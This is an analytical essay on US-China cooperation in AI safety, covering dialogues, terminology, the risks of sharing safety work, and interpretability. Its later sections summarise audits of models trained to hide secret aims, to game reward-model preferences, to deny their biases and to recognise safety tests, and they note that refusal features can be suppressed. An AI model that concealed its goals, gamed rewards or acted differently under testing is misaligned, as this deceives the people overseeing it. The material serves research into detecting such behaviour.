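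Sceptics have little reason to attend these dialogues. Kimmel describes a vocal camp in the United States that regards China as the main AI safety risk. These critics argue that Beijing has an incentive to concede very little and benefits from long negotiations, which delay changes to the status quo. They also point to slow and inadequate enforcement of earlier Chinese commitments on cyber and trade. Kimmel thinks these points are fair but don't rule out cooperation on risks that threaten both countries. This answer is reasonable, but someone who thinks talks help Beijing stall would probably not accept it.

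Some in China also have doubts, at least about priorities. One major state-affiliated think tank was far less worried about losing control of highly capable AI than the IDAIS signatories in Shanghai were. Its report, as described in the newsletter AI Safety in China, acknowledged the risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

Other people may stay away because attending carries risks. Xiao writes that researchers need to be able to take part without fearing that it will harm their institutions or make future travel and academic exchanges harder. If that fear is common, the dialogues are probably missing some younger scientists and company employees, who have more to lose than retired officials.

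### The same words with different meanings

In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Almost anyone at a safety dialogue could endorse this phrase. Kimmel warns that words such as "security" and "controllability" can refer to protecting users, or to protecting a country's technology and national security from foreign threats. An American might think of a model that reliably obeys its operators, while a Chinese official might also think of one that no foreign supplier can cut off.

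The Brookings and Tsinghua teams ran into this difficulty early and began writing glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that they deliberately compiled parallel ones so that each team could see what the other meant, though according to China Daily, Colin Kahl, one of the American participants, described the result as a shared glossary. In Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

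"Loss of control" is an especially awkward term. In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the military law scholar Li Qiang found no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. He proposed one that covers cases where a system doesn't pursue the goals people intended, or where people can't effectively supervise it or intervene. This is close to Western usage, but his entry also includes loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with terrorists learning from an AI model how to make them. Most Western researchers would call that misuse. An agreement to prevent "loss of control" could therefore leave one side expecting tests of whether models follow instructions and the other expecting tighter controls on dangerous knowledge.

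The term "guardrails" has a similar problem. The official Chinese framework that Tsinghua CISS quotes defines them as controls that check a model's inputs and outputs and ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety" of what it generates. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen fits this definition, but a filter that enforces Chinese censorship rules could fit it too. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that the framework is meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Western scientists could readily help protect humanity's survival, but "social stability" might cover political speech. The difference may be shrinking, since Concordia AI finds that Chinese concern has moved from the content AI systems produce towards what the systems do.

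Official definitions are closer in at least one respect, the amount of computation at which a model needs extra scrutiny. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, compares how countries identify such models. South Korea uses a reference point of roughly 10²⁶ computing operations, and a Chinese framework reserves a special tier for systems near the same level. A bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress would set a comparable threshold. A numerical threshold is harder to misread than a verbal description, but it doesn't settle what anyone should check once a model exceeds it.

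### What Chinese experts want, and what they fear

Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation and would begin with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Members of the American and Chinese track-two delegations chose the same subject for a joint paper, Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. The subject also did well in Kimmel's poll, and it is probably the best-supported point of agreement between the two countries' experts.

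Her second area is malfunctions of advanced systems, where she sees room for convergence on evaluation methods, tests before release and incident reporting. The third, which she thinks may be the least politically sensitive, covers wider social effects such as harm to children and lost jobs. She doesn't include interpretability in her proposals. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, her colleague Sun Chenghao names the limited interpretability of large models as a shared technical risk but doesn't propose joint research on it.

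In AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual exchanges on incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming. But she says China would not accept a passive role in risk-assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of skilled people.

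The suspicion extends beyond universities. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, as Thorbecke reports. In his July speech, Xi called for human control of AI but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The worry is easy to understand from Beijing's perspective, because Washington has already justified export controls and blacklists on security grounds.

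Export controls create a problem for Americans who want to keep safety separate from trade. According to Singer, the Chinese side wanted to discuss lifting them at the official talks in Geneva in 2024. Xiao makes the smaller request that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander see leaving export controls out as a way to protect the technical work, but a Chinese participant may see the controls as evidence of what that work is for.

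Cai also insists that AI governance must include developing countries. Their governments may not put safety first. Tanner and colleagues report that most groups ranked safety highest in more than 1,500 written submissions made before the UN's global dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Only governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop their own skills and infrastructure. A state without the staff or computers to test an advanced model may well want those before it discusses how to run the tests.

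## What makes safety work safe to share with a rival?

Some people in China suspect that safety talks are a way to hold their country back, while some Americans suspect that the talks will help China catch up. How reasonable the American suspicion is depends largely on what the two sides would share. A shared definition of an AI incident gives a rival almost nothing to use in a weapon or product, but a reliable technique for extracting all of a model's information about cyberattacks might help the rival a great deal.

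Existing controls on research don't separate such cases very well. Academics who work with colleagues in a rival country usually have to check them against sanctions lists, ask about military links and consider whether somebody could misuse the results. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks deal with the details of a particular technology. Their study tries to do this for AI safety research.

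### Four risks

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which a state could come to regret such cooperation:

- **It could make AI more capable everywhere.** Safety and capability often improve together, and a model that behaves more dependably is also easier to put to use. A state that wanted those gains for itself would lose its advantage.
- **It could help the rival in particular.** The rival might apply the results to its own strategic systems, or learn from the people and resources that the project gives it access to. The country in the lead has the most to lose from this.
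- **It could expose other secrets.** To estimate how much damage an AI-enabled cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know in detail how that infrastructure works.
- **It could give the rival an opening to do harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in jointly written software, or use shared computers for something other than the agreed research.

The study doesn't claim that its list is complete. It also leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so an area it rates as low-risk isn't necessarily worth much effort. A shared definition, for example, might be safe to agree on partly because it changes very little.

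### How four kinds of work compare

The study applies these risks to verification research, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Only evaluations are also on the usual track-two list.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Gains for the rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
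| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

**Protocols** are written procedures and best practices, such as the safety frameworks that AI companies publish or a standard form for reporting incidents. They are the safest to share because they mostly contain what both sides already know, and countries can agree on them without giving each other access to a model. This holds only if the protocols stay fairly general. Two countries could agree on a standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft, but each would want to keep its actual defences secret.

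Protocols are also more political than research. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese actors have pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and then enforced them on foreign companies in China. They could justify this under World Trade Organization rules that direct countries to use international standards. The study treats such misuse as an exception, but it is a reason to care who drafts the protocols.

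**Verification research** develops ways to check claims about a model, a chip or a data centre. A method for proving how much computing power went into a training run probably does nothing to improve the model. The two sides can also decide beforehand what a check may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

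The greater worry is that inspectors would see other things during their checks, such as a data centre's security systems. A rival that helped build a checking tool could also leave a flaw in it and use that flaw later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

**Evaluations** are riskier to share because testers have to get a model to perform as well as it can, and the methods they use may also improve a product. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their systems. A good test also gives a rival a score to aim for. Tests about weapons draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard closely, and joint testing may give foreigners access to the model itself.

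These objections are much weaker for some tests. Bucknall and colleagues see little danger in cooperating on tests for false or biased content, or on the basic science of testing.

**Infrastructure** means the computers, software and organisations that support safety research. A partner could use a shared computing cluster to train a harmful system as well as to run safety experiments, although the other partners would be more likely to notice this on shared machines than on private ones. Testing software is safer to share. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, for instance, are general frameworks for running tests and reveal little about national facilities.

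No area scores above "moderate" for risk, and Bucknall and colleagues say that rivals need not avoid evaluations or infrastructure. But their two safest areas, protocols and verification research, aren't on the dialogues' common list, and evaluations, the only area on both lists, is among the riskier ones. Monitoring is split between two categories. Incident reporting counts as a protocol, while automatic systems for supervising AI count as infrastructure, though Bucknall and colleagues think jointly testing those systems would be less risky than jointly testing models. They don't rate interpretability or guardrails.

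The study therefore can't support a claim that the four areas are the safest ones to share, but it does suggest looking for the safer parts within each. For example, two countries could agree on how to report the results of a biological test, or develop a way to prove that a test took place, without showing each other the questions.

The ratings rest on argument rather than on a study of past leaks, and none of the 22 researchers who produced them lists a Chinese institution. The Chinese government might well rank verification lower if it worried about foreign inspectors.

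What is safe to share can also differ between a company and a state. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the first version of the Singapore text, includes some risk evaluations in what developers would have their own interest in sharing widely. A company might lose no customers by publishing a good test of a model's knowledge of pathogens, even though its government would much rather keep the test secret.

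### The locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating without the right code. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for these locks. A Soviet weapon that went off by accident or in the hands of a rogue officer would have endangered Americans too. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

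American officials reached a different decision on Pakistan. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times investigation which found that they debated sharing such techniques with Pakistan at least twice, after its first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of September 2001. Many of the government's nuclear experts favoured sharing them because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable to terrorists. But officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that a transfer would break American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

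Some officials also feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The same fear had stopped the Clinton administration from sharing the locks with China in the early 1990s. The Pakistanis, in turn, worried that American hardware in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch".

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives another reason for caution about sharing. Policymakers thought that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it might keep them at a higher state of readiness, which would increase the overall danger. RAND also thinks personal contact mattered. American and Soviet specialists had a history of dealing with each other, while the lack of such a history hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan.

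This history is encouraging for AI in one respect, because it shows that a state can help its main enemy with safety when they share the danger and the help is easy to separate from secrets. The need to protect secrets favours sharing principles over finished tools. For example, an American official could explain, without handing over the tests, how the government decides that a model is too dangerous to release.

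It also shows that the recipient has to trust what it is given. Chinese commentators who fear containment, like the one Thorbecke quotes, would probably distrust an American monitoring tool much as the Pakistanis distrusted an American lock. Software that the recipient can read and rebuild would reduce this suspicion but wouldn't remove it.

But the comparison fails in an important way, because many methods for making AI safer also make it more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful.

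### Better brakes and faster driving

RAND describes several ways safety work can be used for other purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings and is the basis of many guardrails, can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to promote the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. A developer could use a test of a model's hacking skills to train the model to hack. Safety research can also lead to general discoveries. For example, interpretability research has occasionally inspired more efficient model designs.

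A method with no such side effects could still be risky to share. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which might help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". If AI systems become more reliable, China is more likely to use them in its armed forces and critical parts of its economy. This could make China a stronger competitor. It could also put somewhat safer but still unreliable systems in places where a mistake might start a military crisis or cause an accident that spreads across borders.

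*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, also lists this effect among the insights from work on competition between AI powers: spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner. How often this happens would depend on whether fear of accidents is holding states back, and RAND offers no evidence that it is holding China back.

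RAND partly accepts the objection that China's researchers are very good and will find most of these methods anyway, but it thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. This also complicates the case for keeping a safety method secret, because if sharing gives China a useful method six months early, China's systems are also safer six months early, and those months may be the dangerous ones.

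RAND still recommends that the United States talk with China about less technical matters, such as risk management, red lines and how to run a safety institute. It thinks Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three Chinese regulations on AI systems then in force required in some form. These recommendations are close to the high rating that Bucknall and colleagues give protocols, but two of Bucknall's co-authors work at RAND, so the two views aren't fully independent. RAND also admits that non-technical help can have the same brakes effect.

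Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is more willing to discuss technical methods. He agrees that the line between testing for an ability and building it can be very fine, but he thinks the deciding factor is how a technique's safety gains compare with its capability gains. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Where exchanging techniques directly seems too risky, he would discuss general approaches to testing instead.

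He also doubts that only one side would benefit from sharing. Chinese researchers have been inventive with much less computing power, and they could make the next advance in safety testing. If the United States had a policy of sharing nothing, it might not get access to that advance.

Sheehan's percentages are hypothetical, and there is no agreed way to measure how much safer a method makes a model, so it would be hard to show that a real technique had a ratio of 25 to 2. His example is still a useful correction to the dual-use objection, because almost any safety method will have some effect on capability, and a government can't decide whether to share a method from that fact alone.

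### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. All the numbers here are invented. Sharing a method pays for a country if

*fall in risk × damage avoided > rival's capability gain × cost of that gain*

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a rival's AI system will cause a disaster, and a safety method would cut that chance by 25%, to 1.5%. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of damage, the drop of 0.5 percentage points has an expected benefit of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 units.

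The method also makes the rival's AI 2% more capable. Suppose a 100% gain in the rival's capability would do the country 100 units of harm, and smaller gains would do proportionally less. The expected harm from sharing is then 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. This is less than the expected benefit of 5, so the country should share the method. If a 100% gain would do more than 250 units of harm, the country should not share it, because 2% of 250 is 5.

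Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different advice:

| Assumption | Benefit | Cost | Share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| A stronger rival costs three times as much (300) | 5 | 6 | No |
| Only a fifth of the damage reaches the country that shares (200) | 1 | 2 | No |
| The rival responds by using the system a third more | 0 | 2 | No |

The second row roughly represents the view of someone who believes AI will decide the balance of military power. They could accept every technical claim about a method and still refuse to share it. Someone who thinks a disaster might kill most of humanity would put the damage far above 1,000 and share almost anything that helped. Better research on capability spillovers wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it is about what is at stake.

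The row on damage helps explain why experts often recommend starting with pandemics and cyberattacks by criminals. A country gains much more from a rival's precautions when the harm would cross the border.

The last row shows RAND's brakes objection. If risk rises in proportion to use, a third more use brings the chance of disaster from 1.5% back up to 2%, which erases the benefit. Sharing stops being worthwhile sooner, once use has grown by 20%. This seems to me the more serious half of the objection, because a rival's later deployment decisions are much harder to predict than a method's technical side effects.

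The formula leaves out exposed secrets and backdoors, which would add to the harm from sharing, and anything the rival taught in return, which would add to the benefit. It also assumes that the rival wouldn't discover the method alone. If it would, sharing only brings forward the gains in safety and capability, so both the benefit and the harm are smaller.

### Choosing topics that leak little

In practice, people planning a meeting can't estimate most of these quantities. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) instead look for subjects on which a rival would gain very little. They consider two dangers. **Proliferation** is the spread of knowledge about how to build AI with more offensive or dual-use abilities. **Unintended capabilities disclosure** happens when a rival learns how advanced a country's AI is, even though that country's government wanted to keep this confidential.

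Most of the topics they recommend concern governance, including lessons from national regulation, red lines, and ways for companies to organise outside audits. Participants can discuss these using published information. Guest and Williams also suggest three areas of technical research:

- **Multi-agent safety** aims to prevent accidents when AI systems interact. Fairly simple trading algorithms already caused one in the "flash crash" of 2010. The research is mainly about what happens between systems, so it may do little to improve any single one.
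- **Power aversion** means training a system not to acquire money or influence that it doesn't need. This could make the system less capable at some tasks, which makes it an unlikely way to help a rival get ahead.
- **Anomaly detection** spots unusual inputs or behaviour. It is a form of monitoring, and it can even slow a system down through false alarms.

On evaluations, they distinguish between offensive abilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, and evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server its developer doesn't control. They would discuss technical details only for evasive abilities, because testers often have to strengthen an ability in order to measure it. A state has an obvious use for a better cyberweapon, but not for a model that escapes all supervision, including the state's.

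This distinction has probably become harder to maintain. Guest and Williams already warned that testing whether a model can operate independently and copy itself might help developers build better AI agents. Bengio and colleagues report that companies released agents at a much faster rate in 2025 and gave them more autonomy. A technique for drawing out independent behaviour has more commercial value now than in 2024, and the same may be true of methods that help several agents work together.

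Disclosure is difficult to prevent because people can reveal sensitive information without mentioning any technical facts. If a delegate says that a company has begun testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, the others may infer that the models are close to having it. A sudden increase in precautions could suggest a breakthrough. If a delegate keeps bringing up biological weapons, the other side might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that a laboratory has found something alarming.

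A rival could use such hints to target a weakness or plan around a strength. They might also speed up the race to build advanced AI, but this is less clear. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Sheehan worries more about sharing too little, because leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will tend to assume it is doing none, and may cut their own precautions to keep up.

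The former American officials quoted by Chow hope for such disclosures, which gives a careful Chinese delegate a good reason to say less. Keeping to published research avoids most of the problem but makes meetings less useful. Guest and Williams accept that participants might learn more if they described problems they had seen in unreleased models, but that this would be riskier. Sheehan would leave the more sensitive exchanges to the official dialogue and use track two for the rest.

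## What could countries share about the inside of models?

Interpretability researchers publish much of their work, often with the code and the models they studied, so a meeting limited to published research would leave out less in this field than in most others. American and Chinese laboratories can also study the same open-weight model without either side revealing anything confidential. It is less clear how much they would learn. In recent experiments, interpretability methods sometimes uncovered hidden behaviour in models but usually missed it, and methods that need fewer resources often did better.

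### How researchers look inside

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the list has 4,096 numbers. Later layers use the activations to predict the next token, so the activations contain much of the information the model has extracted from the text, but people can't understand them just by reading the numbers.

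The simplest tool is a **probe**, a small formula that estimates one property from the activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers that a prompt is a safety test. They collect some prompts that are tests and some that aren't, and record the activations for each. Here is an invented case with two numbers instead of thousands:

| Prompt | First number | Second number | Probe's score |
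|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Test B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary B | 1 | 4 | −2 |

The tests average (3, 2) and the ordinary prompts average (1, 3). Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −1), the direction in which tests differ from ordinary prompts, so the score is *2 × first number − second number*. The tests score 4 on average and the ordinary prompts −1, and the researchers put the cut-off halfway between, at 1.5. A new prompt that produces (2, 1) scores 3, which is above the cut-off, so the probe labels it a test.

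This doesn't show that the model uses the information. If the researchers wrote all their test prompts in formal English, the probe may only be detecting formality. To test whether the model uses the direction, they can change the activations, which is called steering. Subtracting (2, −1) from the new prompt's (2, 1) leaves (0, 2), which scores −2, well on the ordinary side. If the model then behaves differently, the direction probably affects what it does.

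A probe finds only what researchers chose to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) splits activations into a large number of features that nobody has named in advance. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team trained and released for seven of its models. For Qwen3-8B, an SAE converts the 4,096 activation values into scores for about 65,000 possible features, keeps only the highest 50 or 100, and is trained to rebuild the original values from those as accurately as it can. Because so few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for something fairly specific. Researchers identify what a feature stands for by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and asking a person or another model what they have in common.

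In one example, a model answered an English prompt but mixed Chinese into its reply. The team ranked the active features and found a strong one, number 6159, associated with Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the reply stayed in English.

**Circuit tracing** is a way to study how features combine to produce an answer. Researchers estimate how much each active feature contributes to features in later layers and to the chosen word. They discard the weak links to get a diagram of the path from prompt to answer. They then suppress a feature on that path and check whether the answer changes as expected from the diagram. Anthropic researchers used such methods on a model writing a couplet and found that it already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme for "grab it" before it began the second line.

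A newer tool, the **natural language autoencoder**, describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns activations into a short written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that explanation alone. Using the same couplet, the researchers changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, then steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two explanations. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

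### Searching for hidden behaviour

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the tool in an audit of a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a secret aim. The researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly common to all reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these preferences, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor could question the model and use various tools. The audit succeeded if the auditor worked out the motive behind the odd behaviour.

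According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with the new tool won an auditing game 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any training data. Auditors without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Earlier successes had depended on access to the training data, which a company would be very unlikely to show a foreign auditor.

Still, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time in what Anthropic calls a toy model of misalignment. The result also depended on which layer of the model the tool read. At a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular quirks but not reward models. Anthropic built both the target and the tool, and its own model graded the reports, so a replication by outsiders would be valuable.

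Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a broader contest in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, by combining two methods of planting the behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it. Some versions subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, a bias that a government would want to know about before using a foreign model. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time.

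The auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the models. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the inside of the model. It used a second AI model to write many openings for the target to continue, in the hope that some would draw out the behaviour. The interpretability tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools can distract an auditor from better lines of questioning.

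SAEs clearly helped in one case, where the auditor found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with them and 1 of 16 by chatting alone. But two of the tools that worked from outside the model found it 15 times.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether looking inside a model adds anything to what it reveals when asked. They trained 720 versions of a small Google model, Gemma 2, to follow a secret rule when making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. Some versions explained their true rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false one. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

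When the models gave false explanations, an auditor who saw only their decisions was right 75.0% of the time. The best interpretability tool, which estimates how much each fact influenced the answer, raised this to 78.7%. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit tracing made no reliable difference, and the SAE readings did no better than chance at identifying which facts the rule used. When the models gave truthful explanations, asking them worked at least as well as any of the tools.

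A small model with a short artificial rule isn't much like a commercial system. But it should be an easier case, so the weak results are discouraging for audits of larger models.

### Why the subject is easy to agree on

Both governments can understand the purpose of interpretability, because it might show a model's goals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

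The written explanations could help countries check whether a model recognises safety tests. Anthropic reports that the explanations indicated Claude registered it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. If a rival's model passed every safety test, both Beijing and Washington would want to know whether it passed because it recognised the tests.

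Researchers in both countries also have the material to work with. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope* because the cost of training SAEs limited research outside industry. Alibaba's team released similar SAEs for Qwen two years later, and Sheshadri and colleagues made versions of their test models from Qwen as well as Llama. This is already a loose form of coordination that didn't need a government to arrange it.

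Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have also worked with researchers in China more often than with those in any other foreign country, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

Experts may also agree easily on interpretability because a government can endorse it without regulating a company or letting anyone into a laboratory. They may therefore name it as a good subject for cooperation without expecting much to change.

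### What a rival could gain

Of the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe, the spread of more capable AI has attracted the most attention here. RAND traces more efficient designs to interpretability, though it doesn't name them. These designs are no safer, but they are easier to build for developers short of advanced chips, including Chinese developers under American export controls.

The clearest case is probably H3, a language-model design from December 2022. Anthropic researchers had earlier described "induction heads", parts of a model that detect when a pattern recurs in a text and copy what followed it the first time. If "Dr Patel" appears early in a story, for example, they help the model predict "Patel" after the next "Dr". H3's designers drew on this research when they looked for an alternative to attention, the mechanism that compares each token with the others in the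 text.

H3 could greatly reduce the computation needed for long texts. The computation for attention grows with *n*², where *n* is the number of tokens, while the equivalent computation in H3 grows with *n* log *n*. If a text grows from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, attention needs 100 times as much computation and H3's method about 12.5 times as much. A later design, Hyena, drew on the same research.

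But H3 relied mainly on earlier mathematics unrelated to interpretability, and neither design replaced attention in the leading models. Related designs have since reached some released models, usually combined with attention, but it is hard to say how much the work on induction heads contributed to them. Interpretability seems to have had little effect on new designs so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because a single discovery that changed how everyone builds models could outweigh all the failures.

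A more ordinary spillover is better debugging. The Qwen team used SAE features during training to reduce unwanted language-switching and endless repetition. Anthropic used written explanations to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and traced the fault to badly translated training examples. These repairs make a product more useful, but they don't look like a strategic breakthrough. Developers in both countries can already read about the methods.

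The second risk, that sharing particularly benefits the rival, is small for published methods and larger for unpublished ones. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and interpretability researcher, has said that the company considers no research area "blanket safe to publish". It weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI. Governments could reasonably do the same for joint projects.

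The risk of exposing secrets depends almost entirely on the model, and an open-weight model has few secrets left to expose. For a closed model, a natural language autoencoder is nearly as sensitive as the model itself, because both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of the model. The autoencoder's explanations can also reveal training data. In Anthropic's audit, they sometimes named the invented Oxford study, although nobody had given the tool the documents about it. A foreign team with such access to a commercial model might learn a lot about how its developer trained it.

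The last risk is that a partner uses the work to do harm. Anyone who finds the features behind a model's refusals can suppress them as easily as strengthen them. This probably adds little danger for open-weight models, since users can already remove refusals by retraining. As with other jointly written software, each side would want to rebuild shared tools from published code in case the other had tampered with them.

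Joint interpretability work on open-weight models would probably rate close to verification research on the risk scale that Bucknall and colleagues use, with minimal risk on most counts. Joint interpretability work on a closed model looks riskier than joint evaluations, because testers often need only the model's answers, while interpretability researchers need its parameters or activations.

### Projects that could start now

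A **shared benchmark for explanations** may be the most useful project. An American team could plant hidden behaviours in a Qwen model and a Chinese team could plant others in Llama. The teams would then swap models and look for each other's hidden behaviours. Each would learn how well its tools work against people who think differently about what to hide, without having to reveal anything about its country's best systems. Sheshadri et al. and Zhong et al. have released their models and code, which the teams could build on.

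The planted behaviours would need careful design. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a strong correlation (0.79) between how readily a test model voiced its planted bias and how well an auditor did by questioning it. A benchmark full of models that readily voice their biases would overstate how well auditing methods work. The benchmark would also need to compare each tool with plain questioning, as *Pando* does, or it might credit the tool with discoveries that could have been made just by asking the model.

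In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) suggest some less artificial tests of whether written explanations can show that a misleading hint influenced a model, or that the model made something up without saying so. Every score improved early in the tools' training, but longer training made some worse. Two countries that compared tools would therefore have to agree on when to stop training them, or at least report when they stopped.

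**Common tools** already exist, but their makers describe them differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs for Gemma, Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen models. *Qwen-Scope* leaves out unusually large activations but doesn't give the exact threshold, so outsiders can't fully reproduce its method. A short reporting standard would solve problems like this, and it would be a protocol, the kind of cooperation Bucknall and colleagues consider safest.

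**Replication on the same model** would test whether the findings hold up. Two teams could choose one open-weight model, agree on the layer and training text, and decide in advance what counts as the same result. Each would train its own sparse autoencoder (SAE) and see whether the same features appeared and had the same effects when suppressed. Agreeing on the training text matters because *Gemma Scope* and *Qwen-Scope* both used proprietary data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a public collection for its Qwen SAEs to make them easier to reproduce.

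*Qwen-Scope* examines whether features that detect toxic text in English also work in other languages. If Chinese and American teams worked on this together, native speakers on both sides could check the labels, which two American teams couldn't offer. They would probably disagree about some of them. For example, a feature that one team called "harmful content" might look to the other like political speech.

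None of this needs a large laboratory. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a natural language autoencoder for Google's Gemma 3 27B in a day and a half on 16 advanced chips, excluding preparatory training. The two teams could do most of the work in parallel and meet only to compare results.

### Why a clean result cannot certify a model

Some developers now use interpretability to supplement their safety evaluations. But the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) says it is unclear how much practical value interpretability adds to simpler methods. It is also much easier to help an investigator find problems than to show that there are none.

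Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden aim, and an audit catches 15% of them without raising a false alarm. The other 85 pass, along with the 900 harmless models, so a model that passes still has an 85 in 985 chance of a hidden aim, or 8.6%. That is only slightly below the 10% chance before the audit. If the audit caught 58%, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, the chance would fall to about 4.5%. Repeating the audit might help less than expected, because a tool that misses an aim once may miss it again for the same reason.

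The detection rate could be even lower in practice, because researchers planted the behaviours in these experiments through narrow extra training. That may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually throughout training.

The tools also capture only part of a model's activations. In tests of one SAE for Gemma 2, with an average of 38 active features, the rebuilt activations missed about 23% of the variation in the originals. A similar SAE with 76 active features missed about 19%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' written explanations missed 20% to 40%. Nobody knows whether the missing part is mostly noise or contains something important.

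A good reconstruction doesn't prove that an explanation is right. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that an explanation can pass the reconstruction test without reflecting what the model responds to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool sometimes invented details of a text, such as a quotation that wasn't there. Researchers can catch these errors by rereading the text, but they can't check claims about the model's motives this way. Reading every token also becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and an AI agent can produce far more than that in one task.

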